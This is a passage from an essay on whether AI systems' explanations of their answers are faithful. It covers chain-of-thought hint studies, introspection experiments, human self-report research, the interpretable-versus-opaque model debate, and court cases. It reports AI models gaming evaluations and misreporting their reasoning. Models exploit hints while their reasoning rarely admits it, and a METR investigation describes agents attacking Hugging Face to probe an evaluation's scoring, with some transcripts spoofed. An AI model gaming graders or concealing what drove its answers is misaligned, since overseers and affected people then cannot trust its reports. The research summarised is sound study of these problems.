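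A model's explanation of its answer may draw on the computation that produced the answer, because a transformer's attention blocks have access to activations from earlier tokens. The explanation can therefore be accurate. But ordinary training rewards replies that people are likely to write or approve of. The people who judge a reply cannot see whether it matches the activations, so a false explanation that reads well can score as highly as a true one.

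A model writes its chain of thought before the answer, so each step becomes part of the input for later tokens and can affect the answer, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do.

### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the Anthropic study that traced the answer about Dallas, also traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The attribution graph shows two parallel routes. One group of features estimates the total at roughly 92. Another works out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

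When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it gave the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. That method justifies the answer, but it doesn't describe what the graph shows. The researchers think the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training on sums rewarded any internal method that gave the right total, while the model learned to explain sums from texts in which people describe carrying the 1.

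The mismatch is harmless here because both methods give the same total. It would matter if a model advised a bank to refuse a loan because of the applicant's postcode but then gave a sensible explanation about debt.

### Hints that change the answer

Tracing how a network produced an answer takes hours, so in most experiments on models' stated reasons, researchers add something to the prompt to influence the answer, then check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

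In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested how biased prompts affected the answers and written reasoning of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, one version of the prompts contained multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first, and the models then favoured the first option in new questions. Other prompts suggested an answer outright. Across 13 kinds of task, such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The written reasoning gave other grounds for the favoured option and almost never mentioned the bias.

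Later reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers and leads models to write long chains of thought. In 2025 Anthropic tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time, according to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Anthropic also trained models in a setting that rewarded exploiting hints. The models learned to exploit them, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

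Even so, training models to reason seems to have made them more likely to report what influenced their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training.

Young's own experiment covers 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that wrong answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. This happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint, and found that it did in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger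 models did not do clearly better. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint in favour of a wrong answer | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as correct | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone found it by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

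(The table leaves out the sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to first place and seldom changed a model's choice.)

Three studies have found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges hints at rates of 39%, 59% and about 75%. Young attributes the gap between the lowest and highest rates to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgment. The standard makes a large difference. For the professor hint, one method gave a rate of 53.9%, while another that began by searching for key phrases gave 97.3%. A chain of thought can mention the professor and then argue for the same option as if the professor's opinion had played no part. These percentages are therefore poor estimates of how faithful a model is in general, though every study found that some influences went unacknowledged.

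People who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the final answer in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress acknowledgment of the hint. However, the models were prompted only to select one option, so some answers may have been too short to contain any reasons.

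These experiments are unusually informative about single outputs. The same model gave a different answer without the hint, so an explanation that doesn't mention the hint omits a cause of the answer. But the method only detects causes that the researchers planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions by checking for contradictions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. If it does this regularly, something other than the arguments is probably producing the yes. Reasoning models did better than others on these tests but still showed the problem.

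### When the written steps do the work

A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token. If a problem needs more steps than the layers can carry out at once, the model has to write down intermediate results, which it can then use as input for later tokens. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had written out each digit and each carry of a very long sum before answering, the written steps would have been part of how it got the total.

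Researchers test this by altering the written reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly by task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also used inserted errors and concluded that task difficulty affects how much the reasoning matters. Work from 2025 by Scott Emmons and colleagues suggests that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A model can easily follow a hint that names an option without writing any reasoning, so the hint experiments may make chains of thought look less faithful than they are on hard problems.

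Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each written step matters. They cut off a small Qwen model's reasoning after every step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as the original. The importance of a step is then

share reaching that answer after the step − share reaching it before the step.

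In one geometry problem, the model wrote that there might be an error in the setup, but this step made no difference. A later step with similar wording, about a possible error in the coordinates of point A, uncovered a wrong sign and raised the share from about 52% to about 94%.

On the hardest competition problems, nearly every response contained at least one step that clearly changed the share by more than 10 percentage points. Such steps were less common on easier problems. This is good evidence that written reasoning affects answers to hard problems, but it is not obvious from the text which steps matter. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps, the models did better than a simple baseline but far worse than was possible using the measurements.

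A step that scores zero may still be part of necessary reasoning. The model keeps reasoning in each of the 50 continuations, so if it reaches the same idea a few lines later, removing that idea once has no effect. Deleting the bread videos from the YouTube viewer's history raised the same problem.

An explanation can also be useful without being complete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a test in which a second model predicts how the first will answer a related question, with and without the first model's explanation. Suppose the first model attributes a patient's risk of heart disease to high blood pressure. If the explanation is informative, it should help the second model predict the answer for a similar patient with normal blood pressure. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. They also helped more than explanations from outside models, which suggests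 that they contain information an observer could not infer from the answers.

This is the strongest result in favour of models' explanations, but it describes an average. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with their own statements, includes a way to check the explanation of a single answer. The user changes the factor given as decisive in the chain of thought and runs the model again. If debt was the stated reason for a loan recommendation, and the recommendation stays the same with no debt, the stated reason was probably wrong. If the recommendation changes, debt did matter, although an unstated factor may have mattered too.

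Investigators already use such texts to infer motives. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a report on OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints part of the report, says that two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. A conclusion based on many transcripts can still hold if some are false, but it is weaker evidence of why a particular agent took a particular step, because that agent's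 transcript might be false or leave out what mattered.

### Tests of introspection

In people, introspection means looking at one's own mental states directly instead of inferring them from behaviour. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out four conditions that a model's report must meet to count as introspective:

- It must be accurate.
- It must depend on the internal state, so that a change in the state would change the report.
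- The influence must stay inside the network, which rules out a model that notices something odd in its own earlier text and draws a conclusion from that.
- The report must come from a representation of the state itself, and not from simply turning the state into words.

Researchers can most easily check a model's report about its internal state when they have created that state themselves. Lindsey tested Claude models this way in 2025, in experiments described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He recorded the activations that go with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In the capital-letters trial, the model reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept".

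Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the test, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, even with the injection at the most favourable layer and strength. It almost never reported an injection when there was none. Lindsey also checked that the injections did not simply make the model say yes, by asking it unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word a mistake. When he also added the concept of bread to the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. So its answer depended partly on earlier activations, not just on the visible text. The reasons were still false, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

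A model's answer about its own state can depend heavily on how researchers ask. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model asked whether someone had injected a concept gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the researchers added an explanation of how a model might have access to its earlier activations, the probability with an injection rose to 39.9%, while the false-alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model can therefore have information about its own state that its answer to an ordinary question does not reveal.

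Other results are less favourable. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, who asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Lindsey also warns that injection is unlike anything that happens in normal use. Detecting a strong injected concept is also easier than identifying which of many ordinary influences decided an answer, which is what a refused loan applicant would want to know.

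### People's reports of their own reasons

Defenders of AI often reply that people cannot explain themselves either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents the classic evidence for this.

In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named examples of various products. Some had learned "ocean-moon", which should bring the detergent Tide to mind. Across eight such cues, the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had given it, students almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all could remember them. They gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide".

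In another study, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. No shopper mentioned the position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Many got stuck until Maier, as if by accident, set one cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questions. Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help anyone solve the problem. All of them credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

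Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with general theories about what usually causes what. In one study, students read a passage from a novel, and some versions left out a description of a messy crib. The description had no measurable effect on the passage's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read the description predicted nearly the same effect, so an outsider could have guessed most of what the readers reported. By contrast, the models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gave explanations more informative than an outsider's, although the tasks differ too much to rank models above people.

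The psychologists acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that a person who named another cause may have been right that it mattered more. They also did not claim that people can never report their reasons accurately. Some later psychologists criticised the statistics in related studies and recommended asking when people can report their reasons accurately.

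### The double standard argument and its critics

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues draw on evidence that people are opaque and argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. A loan officer can explain a refusal by saying that she wanted to avoid a loss and believed the applicant would not repay. This justifies the decision without describing anything in her brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour, by beliefs and desires, the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that automated decisions should usually come with the same kind of explanation rather than one about the system's inner workings.

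Zerilli adds in a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, that the explanation must track the system's behaviour. This condition excludes many of the explanations in the hint experiments. If a professor's opinion decided a model's answer but the model defends it with an argument from chemistry, someone who believes the explanation would not expect the answer to change when the opinion is removed.

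Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, is willing to grant that AI is at least as transparent as people, but denies that the same transparency is enough for both. He argues that the hidden processes behind human decisions are similar from person to person, change slowly and are relatively safe, whereas AI systems differ widely and change fast. A new system might therefore discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for, unlike people, whose prejudices will stay familiar. Hill does not measure any of this, but Young's results fit the claim that AI systems vary, since the share of acknowledged hints ranged from about 40% to 90% among models that answered the same questions.

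Another reply is that people can reasonably expect more from a system that engineers can inspect and change than from a person. Nisbett and Wilson could only compare groups. About half of the students who named Tide after learning the word pair would have named it anyway, and nobody could tell which half. Young could run the same model with and without a hint and identify the individual answers that changed, which no employer can do with a loan officer.

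Some philosophers also point out that giving a reason commits a person to it. In one series of experiments, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice and explained a choice they had not made. When they later chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended. Colleagues will also criticise a loan officer who refuses one applicant for having too much debt and then approves another who owes more and is otherwise the same. A language model's stated reason stays in its input for the rest of the conversation and may keep later answers consistent with it. A conversation about the next applicant normally starts without that text, so the reason has no effect there unless the operator supplies it again or trains the model on it.

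## Readable models and outcome testing as alternatives

Saliency maps, attribution graphs and chains of thought are attempts to explain a model that nobody can read. Some researchers would rather do without such explanations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants courts, lenders and hospitals to use interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can follow. The philosopher Alex John London thinks hospitals can use opaque models if careful tests show that they work.

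### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates an opaque one. If the imitation matched the opaque model on every input, people could read the imitation and would not need the original. An imitation that agrees with the opaque model only 90% of the time, for example, misdescribes it in one case in ten.

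Even where the two models agree, they may rely on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear formula to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that includes race could predict the scores well even if COMPAS never used race.

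This argument is strong against a model that imitates another across all inputs, but weaker against an explanation of one output. For example, the statement "Another $10,000 of income would have got you the loan" is completely true of the loan network and far shorter than the network.

Rudin also objects to such explanations because people often have to combine a score with facts the model never received. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, for example, and judges are supposed to allow for it themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though they could see the omission at once in a readable model. Clerks also have more chances to make mistakes when a model is complicated. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person, and if clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

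### Three rules for predicting an arrest

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
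4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the search keeps a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard in theory, but it took less than a minute on these records.

The list predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences. Anyone can see that the prediction would have been different with one prior offence or at age 24. They can also see that the list treats 19-year-old men and women differently, and can object to that.

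A reader still has to take some care. A 19-year-old man with five prior offences meets the first rule, so the list labels him because of his age and sex, but the third rule would give him the same prediction at 30. *No silver bullet* argues against Rudin that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and that such models still need explaining. Explaining three rules takes a few seconds, but explaining a decision tree with hundreds of branches would take much longer.

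Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar error rates on the Florida records. This is weak evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS is not a machine learning model. Experts designed it, and according to Rudin its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it, so the comparison is between a readable model and a secret one. Rudin also cites studies in which readable and standard machine learning methods predicted new arrests about equally well, which are more relevant to her claim.

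### Accuracy on tables of data

The best comparisons use tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a named fact such as age or blood pressure. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tested a kind of model that adds up separate contributions:

score = constant + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

A person can view each fᵢ as a curve for one input and each fᵢⱼ as a coloured map for a pair of inputs. The pair terms let the model learn rules like the one behind the fraud alarm. The explainable boosting machine is a widely used version of this design.

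The researchers used models to predict which pneumonia patients would die and which hospital patients would return within 30 days. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died (or returned) than for a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
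|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Curves only | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

A 2018 contest held by the credit-scoring company FICO gave a similar result. Entrants had to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin, whose team won a prize with a readable additive model, reports that readable and opaque models performed equally well on FICO's data.

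In two recent benchmarks, a readable type of model, the explainable boosting machine, was about as accurate as less readable ones. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), explainable boosting machines had an average AUC of 0.919 over 40 datasets, against 0.917 for two leading kinds of boosted trees. The small lead came from 16 synthetic datasets. The published averages imply that all three methods were practically level on the 24 real ones, at about 0.91. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares an explainable boosting machine with newer models, including a neural network and TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, the neural network 0.8432 and TabICL 0.8440. The explainable boosting machine took a tenth of a second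 to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took over 19 minutes.

The simplest readable models do less well. *XNNTab* (2025) tests models on seven datasets, using a score that weights every category equally. Logistic regression came close to boosted trees on some datasets (0.701 against 0.716 on one) but fell far behind on others (0.358 against 0.974 on the worst). A single decision tree scored 0.932 on that same dataset. *XNNTab* also describes a neural network built to be readable, which matched or came close to an ordinary network on all seven datasets but scored 0.064 below boosted trees on one.

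In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, so an engineer may have to try several. Methods that require a small model took much longer to train. Rudin accepts that readable models take more work. She argues that they exist because, when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

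None of these benchmarks tests whether people understand the models. The pneumonia model scores a patient by adding 56 numbers, one from each of its graphs and maps. A doctor can sort these numbers by size and read off the largest. This explains the score accurately, but it is much harder to follow than three rules.

### Networks built to be readable

Readable models are harder to build for photographs and text. A single pixel, unlike a table column called "debt", has no meaning by itself, so a short formula over pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. Researchers have instead tried to make parts of a neural network readable.

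Rudin's colleagues built networks that compare parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. To identify a sparrow, such a network might match its head, throat and feathers to stored examples, then add up the similarities to choose a species. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. The matches are part of the calculation, so they faithfully show what the network used to choose. But a deep network still computes the similarities, and a viewer can't see why it counted two throats as alike.

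A concept bottleneck makes a network base its output on concepts that people have chosen. The network first estimates, say, whether an X-ray of a knee shows bone spurs, and a small model then grades the knee from those estimates alone. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues found that such networks performed comparably to ordinary ones at grading knees and identifying birds. A doctor who disagrees with an estimate can correct it and see how the grade changes. However, somebody has to choose the concepts and label the training images with them. If the network passes on 0.73 for bone spurs instead of a plain yes, it can also learn to encode other information about the image in the extra digits.

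In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformer language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections for a researcher to trace.

The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest set of parts that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted equally well overall. In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the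 text, which determines the closing mark. The entire circuit has nine connections. The models could still do the tasks when the researchers froze everything outside the circuits at average values, but performance collapsed when they froze only the circuits.

For this narrow question, the trace comes close to being a reason, as it does with a linear formula. The researchers also used a circuit to predict mistakes. One model judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10. The researchers therefore expected the model to mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

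Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as ordinary models of the same ability, and they do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They closely studied three circuits, which they chose because the circuits seemed simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that many of the remaining weights have a meaning of their own, which is not true of the weights in an ordinary model tested the same way. This makes sparse models good for research, but it does not reduce the computation they need.

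### Trusting a model for its results

London draws on medicine to defend opaque models. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Plausible theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the disease from returning, and they changed course only after clinical trials refuted the theory. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing is a better guide than a convincing explanation. He would restrict each system to the specific task on which tests have shown it to be accurate.

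On this view, choosing readable models can lead to deaths. In an invented example, an opaque system finds 90 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 85. A hospital that chooses the readable one misses five more cancers in every 100 for the sake of an explanation. *Putting explainable AI in context* sets this argument against Rudin's claim that a readable model could replace any opaque one.

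Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, support the argument with a theory they call computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a system's output if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, a doctor can believe the dose given by a reliable chemotherapy program without following the calculation. Four kinds of evidence count towards reliability: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether results survive changes in the model's assumptions, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgment of experts. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to algorithms across the sciences, machine learning in particular.

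The theory fits some uses well. Beisbart gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with data show that a large share of the predictions are very accurate, so it seems fair to believe the next one. Nobody is owed a reason for a protein's shape, and a biologist who doubts a prediction can test it with an experiment.

Durán and Jongsma also argue against transparency. They say that a method that claims to reveal an opaque model's workings is itself opaque, so it only moves the problem. This is a fair objection to after-the-fact explanations, which Rudin distrusts too, but it does not apply to a readable model such as a list of three rules. They also ask whether making algorithms interpretable would defeat the purpose of using AI, but the benchmarks suggest that it would not for tabular data.

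### The pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a team that included Rich Caruana trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

A less accurate system that used readable rules learned the surprising rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The doctors on the project thought the pattern was real. Patients with asthma notice breathing trouble early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate. Relying on a model that classified them as low-risk might have kept them out of the hospital and without that treatment.

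The team could have repaired the network's handling of asthma, but they rejected the network because they did not know what else it had learned. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but let them change the weight for asthma by hand. The team reasonably inferred from simpler models, which had learned the pattern from the same data, that the network had learned it too, but nobody saw it inside the network.

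Their caution was justified. When Caruana and colleagues fitted the model with curves and pairs two decades later, it showed the asthma pattern again, along with lower risks for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) explains that the old rules had not revealed the chest pain and heart disease patterns and that the network had probably learned them too, so fixing asthma alone would have left heart patients in danger.

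Measuring accuracy on test data could not have exposed the problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of the asthma patients died after intensive care and 20% would have died at home. The test records come from the same hospitals as the training records, so a prediction of 5% looks correct. If a doctor corrects the prediction to 20%, the model's test score gets worse.

London replies that the network predicted who dies under the usual care, which was what the records could show, and that the mistake was using it to decide who needs that care. Caruana agrees that the pattern itself is not wrong, and says an insurer setting aside money for treatment would want to keep it. London's remedy is to test a system on the decision it will be used to make. Such a trial would probably have exposed the fault, but only after some patients with asthma had been sent home, whereas reading the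 rule exposed it before anyone was harmed.

Being able to read a model doesn't guarantee that people will catch its errors either. Somebody had to find the rule odd and ask a doctor about it. In apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a formula's weights were worse at noticing its mistake than people who could not.

### When conditions change

A model with a good record may also become unreliable. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with an imagined cancer model in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, a reply to Durán and Jongsma. A toxic factory makes severe cancer common in one postcode, and the model learns to treat doubtful scans from there as serious. The factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, but the model still treats those scans as serious. Some patients have unnecessary operations, and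 because they stay healthy afterwards, their treatment appears to have worked. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. They add that, unlike aspirin, which works the same way from year to year, many algorithms change as they take in new data.

Something similar happened with a real model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes how the model did very well at first but much worse on outside data, because it had learned to recognise a machine that an intensive care unit used for its sickest patients. Rudin uses the case to argue for models that people can inspect. But a test on outside data showed how badly the model did elsewhere, so the case also supports London's demand for testing in every setting where a system will be used.

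### One patient and one decision

Durán and Jongsma do not think a system's reliability settles what a doctor should do. A doctor may be justified in believing that a premature baby has a raised risk of infection and still have to weigh the side effects of antibiotics. The belief itself is also less secure for some patients than the system's average accuracy suggests. Suppose a system is right about 98% of 900 ordinary patients and 68% of 100 patients with a rare condition. Its overall accuracy is 95%. According to *From understanding to justifying*, which applies computational reliabilism to forensic evidence, the theory allows occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall. Testers can report the 68% separately if they think to look for it. The patient would then know how far to trust the output, but not what it was based on.

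Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine Alice, a patient with advanced cancer who wants to live another six months to see her granddaughter's birth. Her doctor would choose chemotherapy, but an opaque system recommends palliative care. On average, the system's advice leads to better results than doctors' own judgment. The system may have predicted that chemotherapy would cause Alice severe suffering, or that it would not keep her alive long enough, and either prediction might change her mind. But if the system merely gave less weight to a few extra months than she does, she should ignore the recommendation. She cannot work out which of these is the case from the system's average success.

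The example is also a problem for Rudin's view. A readable rule that recommended palliative care for everyone over 70 with advanced cancer would be clear but no more useful to Alice. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that transparency supplies the wrong sort of information, because she needs to know how the advice fits her own priorities.

### Where the two proposals conflict

London's objection to readable models holds only if they are less accurate. For predicting arrests, loan defaults and hospital deaths from tables of data, the best readable models usually lose little or no accuracy, so a hospital can use one and still test it as strictly as London wants. The two proposals conflict for scans and free text, where the most accurate systems are large neural networks. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model. Her position is harder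 to maintain for language because sparse transformers are inefficient.

An opaque system that beats a readable one on a benchmark may still lead to worse decisions, because doctors do not always follow a system's advice. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends readable systems by arguing that clinicians may prefer them to more accurate opaque ones. Suppose doctors are right in 80% of cases on their own, an opaque system is right in 90%, and a readable one is right in 88%. If doctors follow the opaque system in a random half of their cases, they will be right 85% of the time. If they follow the readable one in a random 90% of their cases, they will be right about 87% of the time. Trials could test whether doctors behave like this by giving some of them the readable system and others the opaque one, and comparing how their patients fare.

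Rudin would like to ban opaque models from some important decisions whenever an equally accurate readable one exists. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. London's argument also depends on this figure, because without it a hospital cannot know whether choosing the readable model would lead to more deaths.

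## Cases in which someone was owed a reason

A hospital can choose a readable system over an opaque one before it treats anyone, but people whom a system has already assessed can only ask for a reason. A few have taken the question to a court or a regulator, and the records show what the system's owner was able or willing to tell them.

### The Houston teachers

In 2011 the Houston school district licensed a scoring system called EVAAS from the software company SAS. To estimate a teacher's "value added", the system compares the test results of the teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course, according to Courthouse News. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that these estimates made up a significant part of teachers' evaluations for five school years, and that the district could dismiss teachers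 over their evaluations. The American Federation of Teachers describes Daniel Santos, one of the teachers who sued, as an award-winning sixth-grade teacher whom the system had rated ineffective.

The teachers wanted enough information to check their scores. SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district, so the district could not have checked a score either. In May 2017 a federal judge rejected most of the teachers' claims but let them go to trial on the claim that the district had denied them due process by giving them no meaningful way to challenge a score. He noted that an ordinary data-entry mistake could make a score wrong. The district had told teachers that correcting one score would require paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score.

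The two sides settled that October. The union's announcement, reprinted in Ravitch's *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (2017), says the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher who has no independent way to test or challenge them.

The obstacle was secrecy, the first of Burrell's three forms of opacity. Specialists can read statistical models like EVAAS, and the teachers had hired a specialist. But a teacher whose class did badly would also want to know whether the teaching was to blame, and test scores alone cannot establish that, even if the formula is disclosed.

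### Loomis and the COMPAS score

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he was the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge received a report with his COMPAS scores, which rated him high risk on all three scales, and mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company that sold COMPAS would not reveal how it weighted the facts about him, so he couldn't tell whether the scores were accurate.

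The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It held that Loomis could check the facts that went into the scores, since they came from his own answers and his public criminal record. It also relied on the sentencing judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. For future cases, the court required a written warning that the method is secret and that the scores are based on groups of offenders, and it told judges not to use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

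Loomis therefore got his inputs and outputs but not the calculation that connected them. The applicant refused by the linear loan formula would be in the same position if the lender confirmed her income, debt and years in the job but kept the weights secret. She could correct a wrong figure but not learn that debt had lowered her score by 6 points.

Secrecy was the main cause here too, but lack of training also contributed. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers.

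### The Apple Card

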